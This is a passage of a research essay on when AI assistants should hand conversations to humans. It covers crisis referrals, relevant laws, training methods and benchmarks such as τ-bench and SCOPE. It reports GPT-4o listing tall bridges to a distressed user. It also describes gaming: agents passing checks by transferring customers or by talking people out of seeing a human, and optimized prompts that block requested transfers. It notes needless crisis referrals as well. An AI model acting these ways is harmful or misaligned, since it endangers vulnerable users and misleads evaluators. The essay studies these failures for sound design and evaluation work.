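False alarms are tolerable for a banner, which users can ignore, but not for a message to a relative. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that uses human reviewers to screen for them. An adult user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept. If the software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then aim to assess the case in under an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in. The message includes nothing from the chat itself.

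This feature is close to a handoff, but nobody takes over the conversation. The reviewers do not talk to the user, and the friend has to start a new conversation without having seen the old one. An hour can also be too long in an emergency, so the feature can only supplement the hotlines that ChatGPT still recommends.

Trusted Contact helps only people who set it up in advance. Someone who confides in a chatbot because nobody they know will hear about it may never nominate a contact, or may say less after doing so. OpenAI described the feature at the start of its rollout and gave no figures on how many people use it or what happens after an alert.

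### Whether models refer when they should

Anthropic tested its late-2025 models in three ways, without the instructions that Claude normally receives on Claude.ai. The table shows the share of responses that Anthropic judged appropriate.

| Test | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 (older) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single message showing clear risk | 98.6% | 98.7% | 97.2% |
| A conversation of several turns | 86% | 78% | 56% |
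| A real conversation that an older model began | 91% | 73% | 36% |

Users had shared the conversations in the last row as feedback. Older models had handled some of them badly, and the new model had to continue as though the earlier replies were its own. The rows use different material, so they do not isolate the effect of length. Still, these models almost always responded well to an obvious risk in a single message and did noticeably worse in longer conversations.

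Needless referrals are harder to detect. Anthropic found that its models refused fewer than one in a thousand harmless requests on topics such as suicide prevention research. But a model could fully answer a researcher's question, add a crisis number the researcher did not need, and still pass. The multi-turn test checks whether Claude offers resources "without being overbearing," but Anthropic combines this with other criteria in one score.

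OpenAI's tests have a similar gap. The company compared its October 2025 update of GPT-5 with the August version on more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide, chosen because they were likely to produce bad replies. Automated graders rated 91 percent of the new model's replies compliant with OpenAI's rules, up from 77 percent. According to the update's system card, the main automated measure checks whether the model produced anything the company's policies disallow, so a reply with an unnecessary crisis number would presumably pass.

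Clinicians also compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o and found 52 percent fewer undesired answers about self-harm and suicide. But the raters agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so a 91 percent score against one company's standard doesn't mean that most clinicians would approve of 91 percent of the replies.

Later work dealt with risk that emerges slowly. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 50 percent in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. It does not give the starting rate, so this could be a rise from 40 to 60 percent or from 60 to 90. ChatGPT can now carry short notes about serious warning signs from one conversation to another. In tests that spanned several conversations, safe responses about suicide and self-harm improved by 39 percent.

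OpenAI checked whether the notes made ordinary chats worse and found that users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without them. This is some evidence that the notes didn't make the assistant needlessly cautious, though it applies only to this one change.

Other products have done worse in tests. In *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, a review published by an app maker, Moen (2026) reports that none of 29 mental-health chatbots met a full standard for responding to a crisis. A consumer health chatbot showed its crisis banner in only 4 of 14 test cases involving suicidal thoughts. In another test, GPT-4o listed tall bridges for someone who had just lost their job, a clear example of a correct answer that fails the person.

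These results are compatible with the companies' scores. A chatbot can fail a full standard by missing one element, and the health chatbot may have referred people in its replies even when the banner did not appear. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. But the companies wrote their own tests and definitions of a good reply, so their high scores also deserve some caution.

### Laws on suicidal users

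California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a person's social needs across repeated conversations. Operators must have and publish a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts and self-harm, which must include referring the user to a crisis service. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many of these referrals they made. The count could rise because more users are in danger or because the software refers users more readily.

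Moen (2026), in *State laws on AI therapy and mental-health chatbots*, counted twelve laws on companion chatbots in eleven states as of October 25, 2026. All twelve require crisis referrals.

SB 243 does not apply to bots that companies use only for customer service, so a passenger who becomes suicidal while arguing with an airline's bot has to rely on the developer's default rules and whatever the airline has added. The scope of such laws is disputed. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) argues in *It’s Time for Accountability* for a broader legal duty of care, which could cover how a company's chatbot behaves throughout a conversation.

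An assistant can use one sentence and a phone number to satisfy a requirement to refer people to a human. The "I am not a therapist" reply, which OpenAI forbids, would probably meet that requirement.

### Referring without ending the conversation

Critics of automatic referral worry about the person who finally discloses a distressing thought, gets a phone number in reply, and concludes that the assistant is turning them away. If that person has told nobody else, they are then no longer talking to anyone about it.

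Some people confide only in a chatbot. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports on a 29-year-old woman who told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts before she died, but did not tell her parents, best friend or therapist. Advice to find a therapist would have been useless because she already had one. It would have been more relevant to suggest that she tell her therapist what she had told ChatGPT, and to offer to help her find the words. One case cannot show whether this would have changed anything.

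Her death is also a reason not to rely on the chatbot's companionship. She confided in it, and the people who could have gone to her in person did not know what she had told it.

Staying in the conversation also has risks. Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Faces New Allegations in Teen's Death* describes a lawsuit by the family of Adam Raine, a California teenager who took his life after extensive conversations with ChatGPT about suicide. The family alleges that OpenAI repeatedly relaxed its restrictions on such discussions. That is only an allegation, but Anthropic's tests give a more general reason for concern. Its models did worse in longer conversations, which suggests that an assistant is less reliable when it keeps a suicidal person talking.

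Developers reply to critics that an assistant can refer someone and keep supporting them. In one of OpenAI's sample conversations, a frightened user believes aircraft are stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT tells them this cannot happen and takes them through a calming exercise. It asks whether they would feel okay talking to a professional, a friend or a doctor, and mentions 988. Then it writes "Let's keep talking" and asks what frightens them most.

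This seems better than a bare referral, since the person gets the number and can keep talking. The evidence is still indirect. Clinicians judged the updated model's replies to be better, and people in the experiments on empathy often felt heard by a machine. But the companies' tests cover only what the model writes, not whether anyone called or whether a warm referral leads to more calls than a curt one.

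The claim that curt referrals drive people away is no better supported. Developers could compare how often users stop replying after each kind of referral, but a user who stops may have left to call someone.

A supportive chatbot might also make the phone call feel less necessary. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the assistant from engaging in relationships that undermine a user's capacity or desire for human ones. The company estimates that 0.15 percent of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If someone returns every night and never contacts anyone else, the assistant should probably ask what is stopping them instead of repeating the phone number. They may have called once and had a bad experience, or they may fear what happens after they call.

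The grieving passenger has given no sign of being in danger, so a crisis number would be out of place. The assistant could ask what was in the letters and whether anyone else in the family remembers them. It could also offer to draft the claim and mention its deadline.

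## Training handoff judgment

How developers score an assistant's replies in training largely determines whether it keeps a conversation or hands it to a person. Once a language model can imitate example replies, developers usually have it write new ones and reward those that score well. The scores come from human raters, from a second model that predicts what raters would prefer, or from an automatic check that the task is complete.

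A score that counts only correct answers gives no reward for a handoff. If it also counts unmet needs but ignores employees' time, every handoff looks worthwhile. The table shows this for the four passengers, using the illustrative figures from the cost rule. Each entry is the reward for handing off minus the reward for answering. Training favors a handoff wherever the entry is positive.

| Passenger | Who would take over | Only correct answers count | Needs count and handoffs are free | Needs count and a handoff costs 1 |
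|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the procedure | Any employee | −0.99 | +0.34 | −0.66 |
| Is grieving | Employee with time to talk | −0.99 | +1.54 | +0.54 |
| Is writing for the third time | Complaints manager | −0.99 | +3.94 | +2.94 |
| Wants an exception | Baggage manager | −0.99 | +5.86 | +4.86 |

With the first score, the model learns to keep all four passengers, and with the second, it learns to hand off all four, including the one on the lunch break. Only with the third does it learn to keep some and hand off others. But that score depends on guesses about how likely each passenger is to need a person and how much the employee would help.

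Many existing scores resemble the first. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reviewed ten influential evaluations and found that only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Automatic checks in customer service can also reward a needless handoff by accident. *MemComposer* (2026), a method for training agents to use their memories, includes a rubric for reviewing service conversations that passed such a check. The rubric counts a pass as fake if the result was right only by luck, for example because the agent transferred the customer instead of solving the problem, or because the customer gave up. This can easily happen when a task requires no change to the company's records, such as answering a question about how to claim for a lost bag, since an agent that does nothing leaves the records correct.

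The rules of a simulated company also affect what a model learns about handoffs. *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a benchmark set in an imaginary bank, generally allows an agent that can handle the issue itself to transfer a customer only after the customer has asked for a human four times. A model trained to do well on it would learn to delay transferring people who have clearly asked for a human.

### Where labels could come from

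Experts can read old conversations and mark the points where a person should have taken over. Five experts did this for the Taobao data Liu and colleagues used. One expert labeled each conversation and another checked at least half. Their agreement was very high (kappa of 0.92 for clothing and 0.89 for makeup, where 1 is perfect agreement). But they followed explicit rules and saw only the text, so they could agree and still miss a need the customer never put into words.

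Their labels also grouped different problems together. In the conversation about dull skin, *A Role-Selected Sharing Network for Joint Machine-Human Chatting Handoff* (2021) labels both the chatbot's useless suggestion and the customer's two annoyed replies "transferable." A model trained on this label cannot learn whether the customer needed a person or just a better answer.

Experts seem to agree less about distress. *DistressBench* (2026) scores replies to people in crisis on seven dimensions, using criteria written by clinicians. The clinicians agreed least, at 75.1 percent, on whether a reply had identified the person's distress, because some thought the reply had to name the distress and others didn't. They were judging replies rather than who needs a human, but anyone labeling handoffs would face similar disagreements.

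Customers could instead say how they felt. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) collected 2,148 written service conversations, some of them about air travel, and compared how participants said they felt with how outsiders judged their emotions. But the 179 participants were acting out scenarios, and the people playing the chatbot steered them toward a good, neutral or bad ending.

Ratings from real customers are easy to collect, but few people give them. In the Alibaba data from Wang and colleagues, customers rated only 17 percent of chats. A low rating may also reflect dislike of the chatbot or the outcome. The chats Alibaba's AI finished alone got lower ratings but no more repeat contacts. A developer who treated each low rating as a missed handoff would therefore train the model to hand off many people whose problems it had solved.

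Data on repeat contact is available for every customer. But at Alibaba, counting every return within a week as a missed handoff would label 43 percent of all chats as missed handoffs. It would also miss the passenger who wanted an exception to the compensation limit but took the limit as final and never wrote again.

### Why past handoffs are a poor guide

A company might train a model on the outcomes of years of past transfers. But its records show only what happened to each customer after one choice, to transfer them or not, and not what would have happened after the other. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) illustrates it with bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial without reoffending only if it releases them.

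Suppose the airline hands off only passengers who are already furious. They later give an average rating of 2.5 out of 5, while passengers who stay with the assistant give 3.5. A model trained on these figures would predict that handoffs lower ratings. But if the furious passengers would have given a 2 without an employee's help, the handoffs raised their ratings by half a point. A model trained on the poor results after emotional handoffs at Alibaba could make the same error.

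*Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) argues that standard learning to defer does not work with selective labels, because it needs the true answer for every case to judge the human's decisions. Need-based handoffs have no true answer at all, only an outcome that depends on who handled the conversation.

Software agents offer a way around this because they can attempt the same task twice. In *TACIT-Switch*, Lei and Huang (2026) trained a system to decide when a cheaper model should permanently hand a task to a stronger one. During training, each model attempts every task from the beginning. If the cheaper model fails and the stronger one succeeds, a "teacher" reads the failed attempt and marks roughly when a switch would have been useful and still in time. If both fail, there is no evidence that switching would have helped. Lei and Huang point out that a plain "do not hand off"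 label can mean either that the task is going well or that neither model can rescue it.

At each step, their system then multiplies the estimated chance that the strong model would succeed by the estimated chance that the trouble so far justifies a switch. The first estimate works much like r in the cost rule, because it prevents an expensive handoff to a model that cannot help. In a simulation, the method completed 74 percent of tasks, compared with 62 to 66 percent for three simpler methods at almost the same cost.

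An airline cannot send the same grieving passenger through both a chatbot and an employee. It could with a simulated passenger, but the developer would already have decided what that passenger needs. Lei and Huang's strong model also starts each task afresh, whereas an employee has to continue from what the assistant has already said. At Alibaba, this made recovery harder.

Randomized handoffs would give better labels. When it is unclear whether a conversation needs an employee, the airline could decide at random whether to bring one in, then compare the two groups' outcomes. If the answers were correct, the difference would reflect both how often people needed a human and how much the employee helped. The airline would not have to estimate these separately, because the cost rule uses only their product. Alibaba's experiment cannot provide such labels because it did not randomize handoffs.

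This would take many conversations. If 43 percent of passengers normally come back, reliably detecting a fall of three percentage points would require roughly 4,300 conversations in each group. Finding out which passengers benefit would require far more. Taobao handles up to a million chats a day during big promotions, but a small airline might need years to collect enough. The airline would also have to exclude anyone who had asked for a person or might be in danger. It would still be measuring return visits or ratings, neither of which is a good measure of grief.

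### Written principles

The quickest way to change an assistant's behavior is to add a rule to its instructions. *Helping Customers in Distress* describes how NatWest did this for customers reporting fraud. A language model checks for signs that a customer is vulnerable or wants to end the chat, then guides them to a more suitable route, such as a direct phone line to a specialist team. The bank chose instructions over training partly because instructions are easy to change and pose less risk to customers' data.

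NatWest reports precision and recall above 90 percent, meaning that more than nine in ten handoffs were appropriate and the system caught more than nine in ten cases that called for one. But the test used a set of trigger phrases, so it shows only that the system recognizes the kinds of statements its developers thought of. It could still miss someone who expresses grief in other words.

Developers can also train a model to follow written rules more faithfully. *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (2026) trained a debt-collection voice agent on many randomly generated versions of the legal procedures, then tested it on a family of procedures absent from training. The paper did not include a comparison without the random variation, so it does not show how much the variation helped. The same approach could teach an assistant to obey a rule like "pass a third contact to the complaints manager,"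 which the assistant can check against the file. The approach would help less with "hand off when the answer does not meet the need," because following that rule requires the judgment the assistant lacks.

### Examples with reasoning

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model to reproduce example responses, which can include the reasoning behind them. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used it to teach Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, when to escalate.

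The training examples came from the tasks on hotel bookings, loans and toxic comments. The prompts stated the costs in four different wordings, with a wrong answer 2, 4, 8, 10, 20 or 50 times as costly as an escalation. Each target response followed a template that took the accuracy from the hint in the prompt, subtracted it from 100 percent to get the error rate, and multiplied that by the cost ratio. If the result was above 1, the model should escalate. For example, a hint of 91 percent and a ratio of 20 give 0.09 × 20 = 1.8, so the model should escalate.

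The trained model's decisions matched the ideal rule almost perfectly. It scored 100 percent on the loans and toxic comments under all three wordings tested, and at least 98.3 percent on the hotel bookings. It also scored 100 percent on choosing between films, a task it wasn't trained on. With prompting alone, the same model had scored at most 78.8 percent.

When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hint, the score fell to 84.7 percent on hotel bookings and 84.0 percent on loans. The model still followed the template and got the arithmetic right, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75 and 85 percent.

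Even the 84 percent figure overstates the trained model's judgment, because a model could make the right decision most of the time at very low or very high cost ratios without looking at the case. If it assumed 80 percent accuracy for every case, it would act at ratios of 2 and 4 and escalate at 8 and above. At a ratio of 4, where the right decision depends on the real accuracy, the trained model matched the ideal rule in only 48 to 68 percent of cases.

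So the model learned to apply a rule to an estimate that somebody else supplied. That is useful, particularly because the skill carried over to a new task, but a few lines of code could do the same arithmetic. For the grieving passenger, the equivalent hint would be "there is a 30 percent chance that this person needs a human," and no airline has that figure. A model fine-tuned on the extended cost rule could do the calculation correctly but use made-up values for both the chance that someone needs a human and the benefit of a handoff.

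Other projects have fine-tuned models to talk to people in distress. *PsychoSafe* (2026) used 7,019 prompts paired with human-written replies that decline a request and point toward support. Another language model added the reasoning after seeing each finished reply, so it may not match the writer's own reasoning. *CARE* (2026) trained a model on whole conversations with counselors to teach it to write "I'm listening" instead of "Don't worry, it will be fine." Both could improve what an assistant writes to the grieving passenger, but neither trains it to decide when someone else should take over.

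### Matched pairs

Preference training teaches a model to favor the better of two replies to the same message. If the preferred reply to sad-sounding messages is usually a handoff, the model will probably learn to react to sadness. Developers can prevent this with matched pairs of messages that have the same question and correct answer but differ in whether the person needs a human.

| | First version | Second version |
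|---|---|---|
| Passenger's message | "My bag has been missing for 22 days. How do I claim?" | The same |
| Airline's file | No earlier contact | Two earlier contacts, and nobody made the promised call |
| Correct answer | The limit, the fee refund, the deadline and where to send the claim | The same |
| Reply A | Gives the correct answer | The same |
| Reply B | Passes the case to the complaints manager | The same |
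| Better reply | A | B |

A model that always favors handoffs, or never hands off, gets only one of the two versions right. A model has to use the file to get both right.

A pair of examples about grief would mention the father's letters in both versions. In one, the passenger says they only need the steps, and in the other, they say they cannot stop thinking about the letters. The better reply to the second would answer the question and then offer a person, since the assistant cannot be sure the passenger wants one. Other pairs could contrast a passenger who swears about a refund the assistant can pay with one who calmly asks for the warehouse search, so that the model does not learn to judge by tone. The examples should also vary what the employee can do. If the only employee available can only repeat the compensation limit, the third-time passenger is better off with an honest account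 of what the file shows.

Nobody has yet tested whether training on these proposed pairs works. Their weakness is that whoever writes them decides who needs a human. Few people would object to the pair about the missed call, but the one about grief depends on a guess that only evidence from real passengers could correct.

Developers often use preferences to train a *reward model*, which then scores new replies. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) found that these scores change erratically when the model is given a description of the user. They gave three reward models the same replies to 127 questions and varied only a short psychological profile of the person asking. When the profile described someone distressed and vulnerable, one model's scores rose by 0.76 standard deviations compared with no profile, while another's fell by 1.12.

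Harry and colleagues conclude that training could accidentally lead an assistant to favor or neglect vulnerable users. But in their results, the two models that scored replies lower for a distressed user lowered them about as much for a confident, ambitious one, so the models may have been reacting to the presence of any profile rather than to vulnerability. Either way, training on scores like these could not teach a model which users to hand off to a human.

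Harry and colleagues want a reward model to give a reply the same score whoever receives it, which would not suit handoffs. Stating the compensation limit is a good reply to the passenger on the lunch break but a poor one to the passenger who has already received it twice. A reward model for handoffs has to score replies by the person's need and ignore everything else about them.

### Reinforcement learning with costs

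In reinforcement learning, a model tries different replies and learns from the score each one gets. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) used this method to teach models to write "I don't know" by giving them an adjustable reward for that reply. A moderate reward reduced wrong answers without greatly harming performance, especially in larger models.

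A fixed reward works there because saying "I don't know" gets a higher expected reward than answering only when the model would probably be wrong. In the lost-bag example, the model can answer all four passengers correctly, so a fixed reward for handing off would teach it to hand off every passenger or none, depending on the size of the reward. The reward has to depend on whether the passenger needs a human.

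A compliance check like the one by Mazza and Levi could provide such a reward. It gives credit when the assistant hands off a conversation that warrants it and when it keeps one that does not. Giving the customer a phone number or a general support page does not count as a handoff, so a model could not earn the reward that way. But the check penalizes missed and unnecessary handoffs equally, and it relies on the company's policy to define which handoffs are warranted. If the policy doesn't account for grief, the model won't learn to either.

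Reinforcement learning requires so many conversations that in practice the customers are simulated, and simulated customers can fail to express the need they were assigned. The self-doubting customer simulated by Deng and colleagues expressed its need in only 55.8 percent of valid conversations. If training penalizes the model for overlooking a need that never appeared in the text, the model learns to guess which customers have that need.

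Penalizing every handoff could also teach a model to talk people out of seeing a human, perhaps by dwelling on the length of the queue. Developers could reduce this risk by removing the penalty whenever someone asks for a human.

### When the label is the answer's quality

What a handoff system learns depends closely on how its training examples are labeled, as one speech system shows. *Local or Escalate?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to have a small voice model answer easy questions at once and pass hard ones to a stronger model, GPT-5.5 with web search. The researchers left the voice model unchanged and trained a simple classifier to read its internal activity just as it begins to speak and predict whether its answer will fail. The labels came from another language model, which judged whether past answers were correct, well reasoned and complete.

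On 240 test questions, the voice model alone got 42.1 percent right. Accuracy rose to 69.2 percent when the system chose half of the questions to hand to GPT-5.5, compared with 60.8 percent when the same share was chosen at random. The system's average wait was 5.95 seconds, compared with 8.68 seconds when every question went to GPT-5.5.

The classifier performs well on the task its labels define. If the voice model told our four passengers the correct compensation limit, a perfect version of the classifier would leave them all with the voice model. A second classifier restricts handoffs further, letting only requests for information go to the stronger model. It filters out remarks such as "okay" and "stop," and would presumably do the same when a passenger says only that they miss their father.

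The method might still be useful with other labels. He and colleagues also trained a classifier on the wording of the questions alone. It did fairly well on questions like those it had trained on, but hardly better than chance on four new sets, where the classifier that used the model's internal activity did much better. A classifier for whether a passenger needs a human might likewise work better if it used more than the passenger's words, provided there were labels for that need to train it on.

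No published work from 2026 appears to train a model to hand off when its answer is correct but the person still needs a human, although companies may be doing so privately. NatWest's system has the most similar purpose, but it relies on instructions rather than training. The older Taobao models were trained on labels that didn't separate this need from bad answers. An airline that wanted to train such a model could start with the repeated contacts and broken promises in its own case files.

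## Evaluating handoff judgment

Companies often judge a service bot by its *deflection rate*, the share of enquiries that never reach a human employee. The rate rises when an airline passenger gets the claim procedure and leaves satisfied, but also when one rereads the compensation limit and gives up. An airline could raise this rate by removing every mention of its staff. Counting repeat contacts helps a little because some people who didn't get the help they needed will write again, but those who give up for good still count as successes on both measures.

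Accuracy is also misleading because most people do not need a human. Suppose 500 of an airline's 10,000 chats need a person. A bot that never hands anyone off is right about the other 9,500, so it is 95 percent accurate. A detector with 90 percent recall and a 10 percent false-alarm rate catches 450 of the 500 and wrongly flags 950 of the 9,500. Its precision is 32 percent, since 450 of its 1,400 flags are right. Its accuracy is 90 percent, five points lower than that of the bot that never hands anyone off.

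The detector may be worth having despite its precision of only 32 percent. With the illustrative figures from the cost rule (c<sub>l</sub> = 1, c<sub>n</sub> = 8), the 1,400 handoffs cost 1,400. If employees remove 60 percent of the cost of each unmet need, the 450 useful handoffs save 2,160. If hurried employees remove only 30 percent, they save 1,080, and the airline would do better without the detector.

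Precision also depends on how common the need for a person is. If half of the chats needed one, the same detector's precision would be 90 percent. To reach 90 percent in the airline's real chats without catching fewer people, it could raise only 50 false alarms among 9,500 passengers, or one in 190.

### Partial credit for timing

A detector that works turn by turn can also be slightly early or late. The usual scores treat a flag one message too soon as a complete error, although the customer may be glad of it. Liu and colleagues therefore proposed a metric called *Golden Transfer within Tolerance* along with their 2020 detection model. If a conversation needs no handoff and the model flags none, the score is 1. If only one of these is true, the score is 0. Otherwise it is

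(1/M) Σ<sub>i</sub> max<sub>j</sub> exp[−d<sub>ij</sub>² / (2T²(1 − λs<sub>ij</sub>))].

Here M is the number of messages the model flagged, and d<sub>ij</sub> is the distance from flagged message i to message j, which the experts marked as calling for a handoff. The sign s<sub>ij</sub> is −1 if the flag is early and +1 if it is late. Each flag gets the highest score it can from any marked message. The score is 1 for an exact match and falls along a bell curve as the distance grows. The formula averages these scores over all the flags. A larger tolerance T makes the curve wider.

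Suppose the sixth message calls for a handoff but the model flags the fifth. The ordinary F1 score is 0. With λ = 0, the new metric gives 0.61 for a tolerance of one message, 0.88 for two and 0.95 for three.

The setting λ determines whether a late flag is penalized more than an early one. At λ = 0.5 and a tolerance of one, a flag one message early scores 0.72 and a flag one message late scores 0.37, which suits a company that cares more about customers' patience than about employees' time. A negative λ penalizes early flags more than late ones. The choice of λ can also change which model scores higher. On the makeup conversations, one of the older models beat another when λ was −0.5 or lower and lost to it when λ was −0.25 or higher.

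The metric has a serious weakness, because it averages only over the messages the model flagged. In the conversation about the "buy two, get one free" offer, the experts marked messages 7, 9 and 12. Liu and colleagues' model flagged all three and also message 10, and scored 0.90 at a tolerance of one. A model that flagged only message 12, in which the customer asked "Is any human here?", would get a perfect score despite missing messages 7 and 9. A company hands over a conversation only once, so it would be better to compare the model's first flag with the first message that called for a handoff.

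### Simulated customers and automatic judges

NatWest's assistant sorts reports of fraud, scams and disputed payments. The bank had no labeled chats to test it on, so it built simulated customers from transcripts of old phone calls. *Helping Customers in Distress* calls these simulated customers digital twins. A language model played each one, using the call transcript, the customer's attributes and the transaction details from the case file. The bank ran about 3,000 cases.

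These simulated customers may have been easier to deal with than real people. The assistant's classification accuracy was 20 to 31 percent higher than the old phone menu's with simulated customers, depending on the language model, but 16 percent higher when the bank's own experts tested it. The cases may have differed too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

NatWest reports precision and recall above 90 percent for handoffs, based on a separate test with set trigger phrases. The bank does not give the share of test messages that called for a handoff, so readers can't work out the precision in ordinary chats, where far fewer customers may need one.

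NatWest also had experts and a language model, GPT-4.1, answer yes-or-no questions about the assistant's conversations. The model and the experts agreed 79 to 92 percent of the time on compliance, factual accuracy, relevance and the quality of the closing summary, but only about 60 percent of the time on empathy and frustration. That may be little better than chance, since two raters who each said "yes" to a random 70 percent of conversations would agree 58 percent of the time.

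A newer model might agree with the experts more often, but even a model that perfectly imitated one expert would often disagree with another. The experts were judging how frustrated a customer might be, and people disagree about such things, as the clinicians in *DistressBench* did.

An automatic judge is therefore suitable for checking whether the assistant handed off, to whom, and whether it mentioned the deadline. The judge should not decide who needed a human. Test designers can decide that before the conversation starts, or ask the person afterwards.

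### Checking handoffs against a written policy

Mazza and Levi test SCOPE partly on handoffs, with 371 customer-support dialogues. Under the policy, a handoff is warranted if the user raises the same unresolved request at least three times. Rephrasing the request or complaining that it is still unresolved counts as raising it again. A message that adds a new requirement, asks a different question or gives information that changes the situation does not count.

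In one version of the program, a small language model judges whether the user raised one unresolved request at least three times and whether the agent's last reply connects the user with a human. Code then compares the two answers. If they match, the agent acted correctly. Otherwise, it missed a handoff or made a needless one.

SCOPE improves its questions by looking for counterexamples. One language model reads the whole program and writes dialogues that the program might misjudge, while another does the same for each question separately. A third model labels each dialogue using the full policy, without seeing the intended label, and the dialogue enters the training set only if the two labels match.

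In one counterexample, a customer wants a refund for a blender that has not arrived. The agent suggests checking the tracking page, which shows that someone at the customer's address signed for the parcel. The customer never received it and requests the refund again. After checking with everyone at the address, the customer requests it a third time, and the agent promises a review within three to five business days. The program counted three requests and classified the conversation as needing a handoff. Under the policy, the second message did not count because the issue had changed from a lost parcel to a disputed delivery, so the agent was right to continue.

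That is a fair reading of the policy, but the customer's need for a person has arguably grown, because someone may have taken the parcel and an employee may have to decide whom to believe. A program that scored 100 percent on this task would follow the counting rule and still leave this customer with the bot. It would do the same to the grieving passenger and the one who wants an exception, if each asked only once.

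The 286 test dialogues are well chosen for measuring both missed and needless handoffs, because half of them warrant a handoff. The agent handled 139 wrongly, missing a handoff in 69 and making a needless one in 70. Always answering "the agent acted correctly" would score 51 percent.

| Small model | Whole policy in one prompt | SCOPE | AFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 56% | 82% | 86% |
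| GPT-5.4 mini | 66% | 89% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69% | 95% | 87% |

AFlow, a rival method, searches for a useful sequence of model calls. It could let the model reason before answering, which SCOPE did not allow. Both methods did far better than a single prompt. The much larger GPT-5.5, given the whole policy and told to reason at length, scored 89 percent. Adding the counterexamples did not improve accuracy on this task (81.6 percent without them, 81.5 percent with them), although it improved results on Mazza and Levi's other three tasks.

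An auditor that correctly judged 95 percent of both good and bad decisions would still leave much for people to check in an ordinary service. If an airline's bot mishandled 500 of 10,000 chats, the auditor would flag 475 real mistakes and 475 correct decisions.

### How τ-bench and its successors score a transfer

The policies in the τ-bench family have strict rules about transfers, but the scores mostly don't measure whether agents follow them. In the original *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an agent passes a task if it leaves the database in the expected state and gives the customer the required facts. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains that the software checks those facts by looking for matching text. Transferring a customer to a human does not change the database. One simulated customer is "in debt and sad today," and the score does not depend on how the agent responds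 to that either.

Barres and colleagues added other checks in *τ²-Bench*, and each task can use some of them. One checks whether the agent used particular tools, which could detect a transfer. But according to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), success on the airline and retail tasks depends only on the database and the information the agent conveys. Success on the telecom tasks depends only on the final state, such as whether the customer's phone has service.

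Suppose the lost-bag enquiry were one of the airline tasks. An agent that gave the grieving passenger the limit and the deadline would pass. It would still pass if it then fetched an employee, even though that would break the written policy. It would also pass if it sent the passenger who was on a lunch break to wait in a queue.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing scores 38 percent on the original airline tasks and 6 percent on the retail ones, because some tasks, such as refusing to refund a ticket, require no change to the database. An agent that immediately transferred every customer to a human would presumably score the same. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) also identifies tasks that call for a refusal as the ones where scores for an agent's results differ from scores for its behavior.

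The benchmark has other faults that its revisions did not fix. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version, reports that some tasks still have no solution or no single correct result, and that the way the benchmark combines scores overstates some models' performance.

Later versions have made the tasks harder without scoring whether the customer needs a person. In *τ<sup>τ</sup>-Bench* (2026), a simulated customer who is transferred reports it with a special marker, which records the handoff but not whether it was a good idea. Another variant, τ-Trait, makes customers impatient, and *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) describes it as a test of whether agents stay reliable with more difficult customers. In such a test, impatience is an obstacle to finishing the task, but for some passengers it is a reason for the assistant to change what it does.

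One task in the simulated bank shows how a benchmark could test for a need that nobody mentions. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who wants to close a credit card because of its annual fee. The bank can waive the fee for a year, but the simulated customer does not know this and is instructed not to ask. The agent passes only if it finds the rule and applies the waiver. Our passenger who thinks the compensation limit is final is in the same position. The waiver changes the database, so the benchmark can check for it. A handoff could be checked the same way if the agent had to record the reason for it and the employee it chose.

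Developers who optimize for these scores may make their agents worse at handing off. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (Zhou, Peng et al., 2026) describes using software to write instructions that would help an agent pass more tasks. The software began with "Solve the task" and revised the text based on the agent's successes and failures. One set of instructions for the customer-service benchmark τ³-bench told the agent not to transfer customers merely because they ask for a human, if it can still resolve the issue itself. A large company whose bot followed that rule in California could break AB 1609 once the law takes effect. The instructions also did not raise the agent's score on new tasks.

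The simulated customers also make mistakes. Barres and colleagues found errors in 40 percent of retail conversations, including critical errors in 12 percent. Closer control by the software reduced these figures to 16 and 6 percent in telecom. That control depends on variables the software can track, such as whether a simulated phone has a signal, and no such variable exists for grief.

### A test for need-based handoff

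A better test could use matched conversations like the pairs proposed for training, but about situations the assistant was not trained on. Suppose a woman asks her phone company how to close her late husband's account. In each conversation, the answer is to send a copy of the death certificate and pay the remaining balance.

| What changes | Expected response |
|---|---|
| She says she only needs the steps | Answer |
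| She says she still rings his number to hear the greeting | Answer, say what will happen to the greeting, and offer a person |
| The file shows two earlier requests, and the company is still billing him | Pass the case to the complaints team |
| She asks the company to drop a cancellation fee | Send the request to someone who can waive it |
| As in the third row, but the complaints team has gone home | Book a call with the team instead of transferring her to whoever is on duty |

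An assistant should pass the set only if it responds well to all five versions. The automatic judge would only have to identify what the assistant did, as in SCOPE's question about the last reply.

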